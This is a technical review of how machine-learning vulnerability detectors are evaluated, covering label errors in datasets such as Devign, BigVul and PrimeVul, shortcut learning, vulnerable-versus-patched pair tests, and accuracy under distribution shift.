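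Other checks of Devign found many more errors. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) judged 68 of 100 functions to be vulnerable and 23 not, and could not decide on the other 9 within ten minutes each. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) had two security researchers independently review another 100 functions, and accepted the labels of 47. Ding and colleagues had three annotators vote on 50 functions, and the majority accepted the labels of 24%.

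The last column of the table gives the accuracy that these estimates imply for a flawless detector on Devign, assuming every "benign" label is right. In Devign, 45.6% of functions are labelled "vulnerable".

| Check | Functions read | "Vulnerable" labels judged correct | Score of a flawless detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* | 70 | 80% | 91% |
| Risse and Böhme | 100 | 68% | 85% |
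| Risse and colleagues | 100 | 47% | 76% |
| Ding and colleagues | 50 | 24% | 65% |

Each estimate has a sampling margin of about 10 points, which cannot explain a range of 56 points. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as vulnerable. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* accepted functions that only call a vulnerable one. The two strictest checks rejected them, because the caller becomes safe once somebody fixes the function it calls. Ding and colleagues also rejected functions that contain only part of a flaw spread over several functions. They found that 58% of their sample was unrelated to security, mostly because the whole commit was unrelated to it. Risse and colleagues suggest that the 80% figure is higher partly because it also covers benign functions, but according to the earlier study it covers only functions labelled vulnerable.

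Risse and Böhme trained six models on this dataset, and the best scored 69.3%. If only 24% of the "vulnerable" labels are right, a flawless detector would score lower than that, though the sampling margin puts its score anywhere from 60% to 71%. A model can beat a flawless detector only by predicting which harmless functions the dataset's builders labelled vulnerable.

Label errors can also lower a score. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection (Experience Paper)* (2023) reports that they reduced the average F1 of mainstream detectors by 20.7% in the worst case, and that two data-cleaning methods improved performance by 10.4% on average. Whether errors raise or lower a score probably depends on whether they follow a pattern. A model can learn that certain kinds of function tend to change whenever somebody fixes a flaw, but it cannot learn random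 errors.

PrimeVul uses a stricter rule. It labels a function vulnerable if it is the only function that a security commit changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability names it. A description that names only the file also suffices if the commit changed just one function in that file. Ding and colleagues checked 50 functions for each half of the rule and found 86% and 92% of the labels correct. PrimeVul therefore leaves out flaws whose fixes change several functions, unless the description singles one out.

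### What a single function can settle

Even when a label is correct, it may be impossible to work out from the function alone, because a flaw can depend on the code that calls the function. Risse and colleagues give a real example from TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, in which a function divides by an argument called `num_splits` and crashes if a caller passes zero. Yet they found 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection at leading venues from 2020 to 2024, and in 88% of them, the models' task was to classify single functions.

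The two researchers who had reviewed the Devign functions also reviewed 100 functions each from BigVul and DiverseVul to find out how common such cases are. They judged 151 of the 300 functions to be vulnerable, and found that none of the 151 flaws could be established from the function's own code alone. Most depended on what another function does or on which arguments callers pass, and a few on global variables, type declarations or the user's system. The researchers initially agreed on 98% of these judgements. Because they found no self-contained flaws among the 151, such flaws probably make up less than 2% of the vulnerable functions in these datasets.

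They also took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent, for each one, a reasonable program in which it would be a vulnerability. They succeeded for 82. This is partly to be expected, because many C functions crash if a caller passes them a null pointer.

Risse and colleagues conclude that nobody can soundly evaluate detectors on isolated functions. Their evidence supports something narrower. Let p(x) be the share of cases in which a function with text x is vulnerable, across all the programs where it might occur. The best possible detector that sees only x is right with probability

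max(p(x), 1 − p(x))

The manual study shows that p(x) is rarely exactly 0 or 1, so a detector can rarely be certain, but it does not show how close p(x) comes to those values. A function that copies network data without a length check is flawed more often than one that adds two numbers, and a detector can learn this. But an F1 of 0.96, the best published score on BigVul, would require p(x) to be close to 0 or 1 for nearly every function. That is hard to believe when the facts that decide whether a function is flawed are in other parts of the program.

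Many models receive only part of a function. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and older code models often accept at most 512. Evertz and colleagues found that 41.7% of the functions labelled vulnerable in Devign exceed this limit, as do 51.8% in DiverseVul and 64.9% in PrimeVul. They give the average as 49.3% in the text and 52.8% in the table. The table's figure is the unweighted mean of the three percentages, and pooling the functions gives 50.5%. Eight of the 15 vulnerability-detection papers they reviewed used at least one model with a limit of 512 tokens or less.

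A truncated function may still include the flawed line, so these percentages are an upper bound on how often truncation hides it. In one case checked, an integer overflow with a CVE entry, the flawed line was past the cutoff. Current language models accept far longer inputs, but that helps only if the input includes the function's callers and the functions it calls.

Risse and colleagues suggest giving models the whole repository, or asking them for a test case that triggers the flaw. They warn that providing the repository may not be enough, because models that ignore the context already score well on these datasets. A working test case is much harder to produce by guessing.

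### Scores without code structure

Risse and colleagues next tested how well a model can score with almost no information about what the code does. They reduced each function to word counts, discarding word order, and trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares the classifier's F1 with the best published F1 they found and with the F1 of a detector that flags every function.

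| Dataset | Functions labelled vulnerable | Flag everything | Word counts only | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

On BigVul, word counts may have helped the classifier recognise copies of training functions, but exact copies make up only about an eighth of the vulnerable test functions. On DiverseVul, word counts were nearly useless. On Devign, accuracy is a better guide than F1, because flagging every function as vulnerable gives a higher F1. The word-count classifier reached 63.2% accuracy, compared with 67.6% for the best published model and 52.1% for calling every function benign. It therefore achieved about 70% of the best model's improvement over calling everything benign.

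A shortcut is a feature that predicts a dataset's labels but is not what makes code vulnerable. Word counts probably also include some real evidence of vulnerability, such as calls to risky copying functions. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that using shortcuts can raise scores on BigVul and Devign, and have not proved that the leading models rely on them. In *VulnBench*, Norton, Eyers and Liesaputra respond to this criticism with an open-source tool for comparing detectors under identical conditions.

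*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) identifies a shortcut in Android malware detection. Researchers often draw apps from AndroZoo, where most harmless apps come from Google Play, while apps that many virus scanners flag come mostly from Chinese app stores. The team built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play, then added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores to one and 1,000 from Google Play to the other. They then trained classifiers using the features of two published detectors.

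A classifier using the features of DREBIN, one of those detectors, had a recall of 96.4% on malware from Chinese stores but 84.6% on malware from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps outnumbered malware ten to one. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned to tell app stores apart. That may not explain the whole drop in recall, since malware that got into Google Play might also be better disguised.

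In a second case, Arp and colleagues examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for buffer errors in short code snippets. A simple linear classifier that used only runs of three consecutive tokens found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets at a false-positive rate of 2.9%, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker. The task evidently did not require understanding how data flow through the program. In some cases VulDeePecker could not have understood this anyway, because it replaces numbers with generic placeholders and limits its input to 50 tokens, which can remove the buffer's size or the length of the data. Some buffer sizes also appeared almost only in harmless snippets; of 116 snippets with a 32-byte buffer, 115 were harmless. This can't have mattered much, because such sizes are rare and the placeholders replace them before the code reaches the network.

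### Edits that do not change what the code does

Risse and Böhme devised two tests that can expose shortcuts without anyone having to guess them first. The first uses edits that leave a function's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming it, reordering its parameters, or inserting comments or code that never runs. A detector that recognises flaws should give the same answer before and after. The procedure has four steps:

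1. Train a model on the original training set and score it on the original test set.
2. Apply one edit to every test function and score the same model again.
3. Apply that edit to the training set too, train a new model, and score it on the edited test set.
4. Score the new model on test sets altered by each of the other edits.

The team repeated this for 11 edits and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy on Devign for six code models that ranked high on a public leaderboard or were closely related to one that did. The last three columns show changes from the original score, in percentage points.

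| Model | Original score | Edited test set only | Same edit in training | Different edit in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | −4.3 | −1.1 | −5.0 |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | −2.2 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | −3.4 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| PLBart | 63.3% | −2.1 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| Average | 65.7% | −2.5 | −0.7 | −3.2 |

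Training on the same edit recovered most of the loss, but training on a different edit made it slightly worse. The models had apparently learned to handle particular edits rather than to ignore irrelevant changes in general. The same pattern appeared on a second dataset, where F1 fell by 4.3 points on edited test data and by 5.9 after training on a different edit. Training on a random mix of the other edits, however, recovered part of the loss.

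Risse and Böhme call this severe overfitting, which seems strong for an average loss of 2.5 points. But a detector that calls every Devign function benign scores about 54%, and the models averaged only 11 points more than that, so the edits removed over a fifth of their advantage. The loss also varied widely between edits. Renaming lowered scores by about a point or less, while adding an empty function and a call to it lowered them by between 1.8 and 18.1 points, depending on the model.

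### Telling a flaw from its patch

The second test checks for the opposite error by removing the vulnerability, so the right answer changes while most of the text stays the same. Risse and Böhme paired each vulnerable function in Devign with its patched version from the project's history to create a dataset called VulnPatchPairs. They trained each model once on ordinary Devign data and once on VulnPatchPairs, then scored both versions on both kinds of test data.

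| Model | Trained on Devign, tested on Devign | Trained on Devign, tested on pairs | Trained on pairs, tested on pairs | Trained on pairs, tested on Devign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | 41.4% | 61.6% | 54.6% |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | 50.3% | 60.7% | 57.5% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | 34.2% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | 29.4% | 57.1% | 54.8% |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | 52.7% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
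| PLBart | 63.3% | 52.4% | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| Average | 65.7% | 43.4% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

None of the models trained on ordinary data did much better than a coin flip on the pairs, and three did far worse. A model that simply ignored the patch would give both versions the same answer and score exactly 50%. If C is the share of pairs with both answers right and R the share with both wrong, then

accuracy = 1/2 + (C − R)/2

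CodeBERT's score of 29.4% therefore means that it got at least 41% of the pairs backwards, labelling the vulnerable version safe and the patched version vulnerable. It must have responded to some consistent difference between the two versions. That difference may have been formatting, since the vulnerable functions came from an existing dataset and the team extracted the patched ones separately.

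Wrong labels also limit the highest possible score on this test. If the "vulnerable" function in a pair was actually harmless, a flawless detector would label both versions benign and be marked wrong on one. Ding and colleagues judged only 36% of the "vulnerable" labels in VulnPatchPairs correct, which would cap a flawless detector at 68%. Risse and Böhme's own check of Devign would put the cap at 84%. Models reached 60% after training on pairs, which looks less poor against a cap of 68%. But very little of what they learned carried over to ordinary Devign data, where they averaged 55.9%, less than two points above the score for labelling everything benign.

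PrimeVul's paired test came a year later, with more accurate labels and more projects. Ding and colleagues kept only pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text, and gave credit for a pair only if the model judged both versions correctly. The original test set had 564 pairs. The last column below shows how often both answers were correct when a model gave the two versions different answers.

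| Model | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called benign | Both wrong | Right way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, fine-tuned | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% | 65% |
| GPT-4, two examples | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% | 74% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 61% |
| Random guessing | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% | 48% |

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 probably had some ability to tell vulnerable code from its patched version, but it was far too weak to check a patch, since it gave both versions the same answer in almost four pairs out of five. It labelled both versions correctly in 73 pairs and both incorrectly in 47, and random guessing would produce so uneven a split only about 2% of the time. Ding and colleagues describe GPT-4 as no better than random guessing, and it scored below guessing on their measure, the share of pairs with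 both versions labelled correctly. That measure favours guessing, which gives different answers to half of all pairs and so gets about a quarter fully right, whereas a model that usually gives both versions the same answer has few chances to get a pair right.

These results are dated, because both models are several generations old. Wizwand's public ranking, *Paired Vulnerability Detection on PRIMEVUL paired (val)*, lists nothing newer than July 2025, so it does not show how the leading models of 2026 would do. Its most recent specialised model, White-Basilisk, labelled both functions correctly in 12.9% of pairs and swapped the two labels in 2.1%. The first figure is about the same as GPT-4's, but when White-Basilisk gave the two functions different labels, it was right 86% of the time. White-Basilisk's percentages fit a set of 480 pairs and GPT-4's fit 564, so the ranking probably compares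 results from different data.

Some evidence on newer models comes from tests of repair rather than detection. Collinear AI reports that the leading model scores below 50% on its repair benchmark, CWE-bench. In one task, agents had to make sure that software revoked access tokens properly. Three of four leading agents fixed the code paths that public documents describe but missed one that the benchmark's builders had added. This is one example from a press release, but it suggests that a model can know a vulnerability from public accounts and still overlook the same weakness elsewhere in the code.

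### When a shortcut is good enough

A shortcut can be useful if it also works where the model is deployed. Arp and colleagues note that whether a correlation is spurious or a valid signal depends on what the system is for. A company that receives apps from Google Play and from Chinese stores might reasonably treat the store as evidence of risk. If it receives apps only from Google Play, the store can't help it identify malware, and it should expect a recall nearer 85% than 96%. The held-out score cannot show which case applies, because the held-out data contain the same correlation as the training data. A malware author can also exploit the shortcut by moving to a different store or inserting the address play.google.com.

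People rarely edit code to fool vulnerability detectors, so the detectors' shortcuts may keep working for longer. If a team uses a detector only to decide which functions to review first, and long functions with many memory operations really do contain more flaws in that team's code, ranking by those features saves time. Even some of Devign's wrong labels are correct if the tool is described as predicting which functions a future security fix will touch. But the team should compare the detector with a word-count classifier, which needs very little computing power. A tool that relies on such features will also keep flagging a function after somebody has fixed it, so it cannot confirm that a patch works.

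Another objection is that paired tests leave out most of the code that a deployed tool scans. Freshly patched functions are rare in a real codebase. Of 10,000 functions, 10 might be vulnerable, 10 just patched and the rest ordinary. A detector that flags 90% of both the vulnerable and the patched functions, but only 0.1% of the ordinary ones, would raise about 28 alarms, 9 of them real. It would still be worth using, even though it would fail a paired test because it flags vulnerable and patched functions at the same rate.

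PrimeVul's full test set gives partial evidence of whether real detectors behave this way. It contains 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 benign ones. Ding and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 0.5% of the benign functions. At that threshold, StarCoder2, fine-tuned on PrimeVul, found 72 flaws and raised at most 126 false alarms, so at least a third of its alarms were real. But it missed 89.6% of the vulnerable functions, so it performed poorly even though the objection is sound in principle.

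StarCoder2's F1 was 18% on PrimeVul, compared with 68% when Ding and colleagues trained and tested it on BigVul. PrimeVul has cleaner labels, no exact copies and a split by date, so the drop has no single cause. Its benign functions all come from commits that fixed a vulnerability, so they are not a random sample of ordinary code. A team that wants to scan its whole codebase would learn more by testing the model on a random sample of its own functions. The paired test is necessary for a team that wants to verify patches.

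## Other projects and other kinds of flaw

A company that buys a vulnerability detector will run it on repositories that aren't in any dataset, and may want it to find flaws that were rare in the training data. Even if the developer has removed every duplicate, corrected the labels and measured accuracy on held-out data with a narrow margin of error, the company still doesn't know R(Q) − R(P), the difference between the detector's error on the company's code and its error on the dataset's distribution.

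Published estimates of this difference vary widely. *VulDec* (2026), a paper on finding flaws in compiled programs, cites earlier work in which detectors lost about 73% of their performance on average when tested on real-world data. It also cites a detector whose macro F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) fell from 0.472 to 0.110. Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025), in *Data and Context Matter*, report a loss of 4 to 6% for their own model.

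A detector's F1 can fall partly because vulnerable functions are rarer in the new test set. Safdar and colleagues mention that VulDeePecker went from an F1 of 85.4% on its usual benchmark to 12.2% on ReVeal's dataset, and that SySeVR, another early neural detector, went from 84.4% to 19.1%. Only about one function in ten is vulnerable in ReVeal's dataset, so a detector that flagged every function would score 18%. If a detector moved there from a balanced test set and kept a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 15%, its F1 would drop from 85% to 53%, even though it distinguished vulnerable functions from safe ones as well as before. The change in class balance therefore doesn't fully explain a drop to 12% or 19%.

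### A bound on the error elsewhere

Learning theory offers an inequality for this situation. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a class of models, such as all the detectors that a given network could become in training. For any model in the class,

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The middle term, ½ d(P, Q), measures the difference between the two distributions that models of this class can detect. Any two models disagree at some rate on inputs from P and at some rate on inputs from Q, and the term is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of models in the class. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of error under P and error under Q that any single model in the class can reach.

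The proof takes three steps. Let h be the detector and h* the model that reaches λ.

1. Whenever h is wrong on an input from Q, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The error of h under Q is therefore at most the error of h* under Q plus their rate of disagreement under Q.
2. Replacing the disagreement rate under Q with the rate under P changes it by at most ½ d(P, Q).
3. Under P, the models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as the sum of their errors under P.

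Adding these up gives the error of h under P, the distance term, and the two errors of h*, which sum to λ.

An ordinary held-out test estimates R(P). A developer can approximate the distance using only unlabelled code, by training a classifier to tell functions in the dataset from functions in the company's repositories. The more accurate the classifier, the greater the distance. But λ includes errors under Q, so estimating it requires labels from Q.

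The missing term, λ, can determine whether the guarantee is useful. If a detector has an error of 10% under P and half the distance is 0.15, the bound guarantees at least 70% accuracy on the company's code when λ is 0.05. When λ is 0.25, it guarantees only 50%, which is no better than random guessing on balanced data. The unlabelled code could be identical in both cases.

λ is probably large for vulnerability detection, because the same function can be harmless in one project and a vulnerability in another. If the correct label differs between the two distributions for 20% of the functions in each, every detector that reads only the function will be wrong about those functions in one distribution or the other, so λ is at least 0.20. Wrong labels have a similar effect. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* estimates that 45.7% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are wrong. If so,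 even a flawless detector would lose about 23 points on a balanced BigVul test.

The bound rarely yields a useful number for modern networks. A network with millions of parameters usually has two settings of its weights that agree on all the code in P and disagree on nearly all the code in Q. Half the distance is then close to 1, so the bound rules out no error rate. The bound is also only an upper limit, so the error can be low even when the distance is large. A detector of unchecked copies might work equally well on image parsers and network drivers, even though a classifier could easily tell them apart.

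### Predicting rank and predicting level

Experiments give a more encouraging picture than the bound, at least for images. John Miller and colleagues (not the Miller who wrote on error bars) tested large numbers of models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), on tasks that included everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, and on most tasks the points lay close to a straight line:

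Φ⁻¹(accuracy under Q) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy under P)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into standard deviations of a normal curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Changing a model's architecture, amount of training data or length of training mostly moved it along the line.

Suppose detectors behave like this with b = 1, and the detector that scores 90% in-distribution scores 75% on the company's code. Then a is −0.61. A detector that scores 95% in-distribution would score about 85% on the company's code, and one that scores 80% would score about 59%. A buyer who knew only that the line existed and had a positive slope could pick the best of the three from their published scores. But without a and b, the buyer couldn't tell whether the best one would score 85% or 60% on the company's code, and finding a and b requires testing at least two models on labelled code from the company.

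The same distinction appears in research on predicting accuracy from unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten prediction methods on 29 shifted datasets. The methods use clues such as a model's confidence, its agreement with other models or the distance between datasets. Some try to predict the accuracy itself, but more produce only a score meant to rise and fall with it.

The line also has exceptions. John Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for tissue slides from different hospitals and for some artificial image distortions. Teney and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models with better in-distribution scores did worse on shifted data. They argue that the way earlier studies selected models could hide such cases. Sanyal and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify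 one cause as noisy labels combined with features irrelevant to the task. A model can fit noisy labels better by relying on irrelevant features, which then lead to errors on other data. Vulnerability datasets have plenty of both, so rankings of image classifiers may be a poor guide to rankings of detectors.

### BenchVul and TitanVul

Li and colleagues, whose count of duplicates appeared earlier, provide the most direct test for code. Their benchmark, BenchVul, covers the 25 weakness types on MITRE's list of the most dangerous. For each type it has 50 vulnerable functions and their 50 fixed versions, so guessing scores 50%. Where there were too few real examples, they used language models to write more. The first author reviewed every pair, and seven researchers checked a sample of 275 and accepted 253 (92%). Li and colleagues also built a training set, TitanVul, by merging seven public datasets,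 removing duplicates and using language-model agents to filter out pairs that did not look like genuine security fixes.

In the latest version of the paper, a model trained on BigVul had the highest accuracy on its own held-out data, 70.3%, but scored 49.3% on the real-world part of BenchVul. A model trained on TitanVul scored 59.0% on its own held-out data, 88.1% on the real-world part of BenchVul and 78.5% on the synthetic part.

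The generalisation gap is therefore 21 points for BigVul and minus 29 for TitanVul. A negative gap that large must come from a difference in difficulty between the two tests, not from the model understanding unfamiliar code better than familiar code. A person approved every BenchVul pair as a real flaw that can be recognised within one function, whereas TitanVul's held-out pairs had passed only an automatic filter. The 70.3% and the 59.0% also come from different tests, so comparing them is weak evidence of which model is better. *Accuracy on the Line*, by contrast, studies many models that are all scored on the same two tests.

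An earlier version of the paper gives results for six language models trained on each dataset, which allows a rough check of that claim. Its scores differ from the latest ones. In that version, UniXcoder's score falls from 77.6% to 51.9% when trained on BigVul and rises from 58.4% to 76.7% when trained on TitanVul. For four of the training datasets, the table shows how closely the models' order on the dataset's own test matched their order on BenchVul. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse. Li and colleagues collected the label-accuracy figures from other studies.

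| Training data | Labels judged correct | Rank correlation across six models |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25.0% | −0.5 |
| CVEfixes | 51.7% | 0.3 |
| DiverseVul | 60.0% | 0.6 |
| CleanVul | 90.6% | 0.9 |

The cleaner the labels, the better the in-distribution score ranked the models, as Sanyal and colleagues' explanation would predict. But with six models per dataset, only CleanVul's correlation is clearly distinguishable from chance. The BigVul models all scored between 51% and 58% on BenchVul, so there was little difference between them to predict.

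BenchVul is not fully independent of TitanVul. Li and colleagues removed the functions that the two had in common, but both draw on the same public datasets. Both were also filtered for fixes that are genuine and self-contained, meaning that the flaw can be understood without seeing the rest of the program. The training and test data are therefore more alike than either would be to a company's code. The filter also selects an unusual kind of flaw. Risse and colleagues found no self-contained flaws among the 151 they examined. Their standard was probably stricter than the filter's, but a test restricted to self-contained flaws still leaves out much of what a deployed detector has to find.

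The comparison with other training data is more informative than the 88.1% itself. TitanVul's lead over the next-best dataset was 5.3% on the real-world part, which puts the runner-up at around 83 or 84%. So models trained on other data can also score well on BenchVul, and not every detector collapses as the BigVul model did. The amount of data doesn't explain TitanVul's lead. In the earlier version, UniXcoder reached only 64.7% after training on all the public datasets combined, 12 points less than after training on TitanVul.

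Li and colleagues then added synthetic functions to TitanVul, and accuracy on the real-world part of BenchVul rose from 88.1% to 93.2%. The functions came from the same generator that filled the gaps in BenchVul. Learning the generator's style could explain a gain on BenchVul's synthetic part, but not the gain on real code. However, the generator wrote self-contained examples of weakness types that the benchmark covers, so the extra data made the training set's content more like the test's. It is still an open question whether the same method would help with a weakness type the benchmark doesn't cover, or in projects absent from all seven datasets.

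### VulGate's small drop

Safdar and colleagues also blame poor training data for poor generalisation. They built their dataset, VulGate, by cleaning and combining ten older ones and adding newly collected functions up to May 2025. It has 236,663 functions, about half of them vulnerable, from 792 projects. Most of the functions are hard negatives, the team's term for functions that closely resemble one with the opposite label. In a typical pair, one function calls `strcpy` and its patched version calls the length-limited `strncpy`.

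Their best model, a variant of UniXcoder that reads up to 1,024 tokens, has an F1 of 88.9% on VulGate's held-out data. They report that it loses only 4 to 6% on PrimeVul and call this the most robust result of its kind to date. The drop was much larger in earlier work by Ding and colleagues, where StarCoder2 trained on BigVul had an F1 of 68% on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul.

However, PrimeVul is one of the ten datasets that went into VulGate. Unless the team removed PrimeVul's test functions from the training data, the model had already seen many of them, so a small drop is unsurprising. The 88.9% figure is also not evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar projects, since all 792 projects appear in the training set.

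Safdar and colleagues built a separate set of 500 expert-checked functions to test generalisation across projects. They report that their model consistently beats the baselines, including by 47 F1 points on one subset of synthetic code. A lead that large is good evidence that their model is better on that subset, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the model loses when the project changes. To measure that, the team would have to remove PrimeVul's functions and projects from VulGate, retrain the model and test it again.

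### Five levels of familiarity

In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) separate several kinds of unfamiliarity that most studies treat as one. They took vulnerable C and C++ functions and their patched versions from PrimeVul, TitanVul and VulGate, limited to seven types of memory and resource flaw. They removed comments and discarded any pair in which either function duplicated other code, which left 8,065 pairs. When a pair was too long for the models, they kept only the changed lines and up to eight lines of context around them.

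The researchers set aside 845 pairs for testing, in five groups, and kept both sides of each pair in the same group. They reserved whole projects first, then later vulnerabilities from the remaining projects, and then unseen patterns. A pattern is a cluster of fixes for the same weakness type whose edited lines have similar wording. The pair counts below are calculated from the reported percentages. Distance means how far the functions are from the training data, on a scale explained later.

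| Test group | Pairs | Mean distance | Both sides right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random held-out pairs | 238 | about 0.49 | 39.5% (with the next group) |
| Patterns seen in training | 160 | about 0.49 | 39.5% (with the previous group) |
| New patterns of a known weakness type | 178 | about 0.65 | 22.5% |
| Projects absent from training | 148 | about 0.65 | 18.9% |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 | 121 | 0.705 | 19.8% |

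The results in the last column are for CodeBERT, a small code model, trained with an extra objective that pushes vulnerable and patched functions apart. Its accuracy over all test functions was 61.4%, while Qwen2.5-Coder, with about 50 times as many parameters, scored 62.7%. An ordinary CodeBERT had an F1 of 85.9% on VulGate but 60.5% on this test set. The comparison is loose because the inputs and weakness types differ, but it suggests the task is much easier when the test set isn't made up of intact pairs held out of the training data.

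The model did worst on unfamiliar projects. Its accuracy there was 51.7%, barely better than guessing, and it flagged 50.7% of patched functions as vulnerable. On the 2024 vulnerabilities its accuracy was 57.4%, even though those functions were further from the training data. The share of pairs it got right fell by nearly half when the project and weakness type were familiar and only the pattern of fix was new.

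Ievtushenko and colleagues point out that a model guessing each side independently would get 25% of pairs right, and that all the unfamiliar groups fall below this. They conclude that the model "systematically" misclassifies the repair. The figures don't support that. A model that ignores the patch scores 50% on functions but 0% on pairs, without being systematically wrong about anything. Combining function-level accuracy with the share of pairs fully right gives the rest of the breakdown:

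| | Unseen projects | 2024 vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides right | 18.9% | 19.8% |
| Same label for both sides | 66% | 75% |
| Both sides wrong | 15.5% | 5% |

Systematic error would produce more reversed pairs than correct ones. On unseen projects the model got 28 pairs right and about 23 backwards, which is consistent with a coin flip whenever it responded to the patch. On the 2024 vulnerabilities it got 24 right and about 6 backwards. So it had learned something about patches that still held for later flaws in familiar projects, but there is no sign that this knowledge carried over to new projects. The shares of fully correct pairs, 18.9% and 19.8%, are too similar to show this difference.

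By the same arithmetic, an accuracy of 51.7% and a false-positive rate of 50.7% imply a miss rate of about 46% on unseen projects, so a team that scans an unfamiliar repository with this model should expect missed flaws as well as false alarms. Ievtushenko and colleagues recommend preparing for false alarms in unfamiliar repositories and for missed flaws in later code, because the 2024 group has the highest miss rate, 45.5%, but the implied rate on unseen projects is about as high.

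### Distance as a warning

Nobody can label all the code before scanning it, so it would help if the detector could warn users when a function is too unfamiliar. Ievtushenko and colleagues tested a warning based on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes to represent its input. They measured each function's distance from the most similar training function as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. They first rescaled the embeddings (called whitening) so that a few directions wouldn't dominate the comparison. The best embeddings came from the third of CodeBERT's twelve layers, before any training on vulnerabilities. The later layers seem to discard information about what kind of code the function is.

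When the test functions were sorted by distance and divided into ten groups of 169, accuracy was 83.4% in the closest group and 47.9% in the furthest. The margins of error are about 6 and 8 points respectively, too small to explain the difference.

Distance is, however, a weak warning that the prediction for an individual function is wrong. Its AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a greater distance than a randomly chosen right one. Distance scored 0.593, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was much better at recognising unfamiliar code, with an average AUROC of 0.739 across new patterns, new projects and later vulnerabilities. This difference is unsurprising given Ben-David's bound, because a distance computed without labels carries no information about λ.

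Ievtushenko and colleagues propose that a tool should abstain on distant functions and leave them to a person. They divide the ten groups into a safe zone (the closest three), a boundary zone (the next three) and a danger zone (the furthest four). Accuracy was 71.6% in the safe zone and 53.4% in the danger zone. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures make it possible to work out what abstention would achieve:

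| Functions the tool judges | Share of all functions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 61.4% |
| All but the danger zone | 60% | about 67% |
| Safe zone only | 30% | 71.6% |
| Closest tenth only | 10% | 83.4% |

The tool reaches 71.6% only by handing 70% of the code back to people, and it still flags a third of the patched functions it keeps. The gain is also concentrated in the closest tenth, which scores 83.4%, while the other two groups in the safe zone average only about 66%. This may be because the closest tenth contains near-copies of training functions, since the team removed only exact duplicates. If so, the 83.4% partly reflects memorisation, and a company whose code has no common origin with the training data would have few functions in that range.

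Ievtushenko and colleagues also used CodeBERT's distances to predict the errors of another model, Qwen2.5-Coder, but the predictions were weak, with an AUROC of 0.556. Qwen's accuracy fell from 68.0% on the closest functions to 53.9% on the furthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78. Distance was therefore associated with a decline in accuracy that Qwen's confidence barely reflected. It takes under 5 milliseconds per function to compute, and may be useful as a rough signal that a whole repository is unfamiliar. But the team chose the layer and the distance measure by comparing many combinations on these test groups, and trained each model only once, so a fresh test would probably give somewhat weaker results.

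They also looked at why the model flags functions that have already been fixed. The false-positive rate was 58.8% in the tenth of patched functions closest to vulnerable training examples, relative to safe ones, and 9.4% in the tenth furthest from them. This is partly circular, since the distances come from the classifier's own embeddings, and a classifier will tend to label functions vulnerable if their embeddings resemble those of other vulnerable functions. The distances are still usable for sorting alerts. Patched functions from unseen projects were, on average, closer to the vulnerable examples than to the patched ones, which fits the high false-positive rate on those projects.

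### Some flaws are harder than others

Distance explains little of the variation between weakness types. The following results are again for CodeBERT with the extra training objective.

| Weakness type | Test functions | Mean distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 234 | 0.546 | 72.2% |
| Unchecked buffer copy (CWE-120) | 82 | 0.595 | 67.1% |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 290 | 0.557 | 66.9% |
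| Null-pointer dereference (CWE-476) | 290 | 0.659 | 60.0% |
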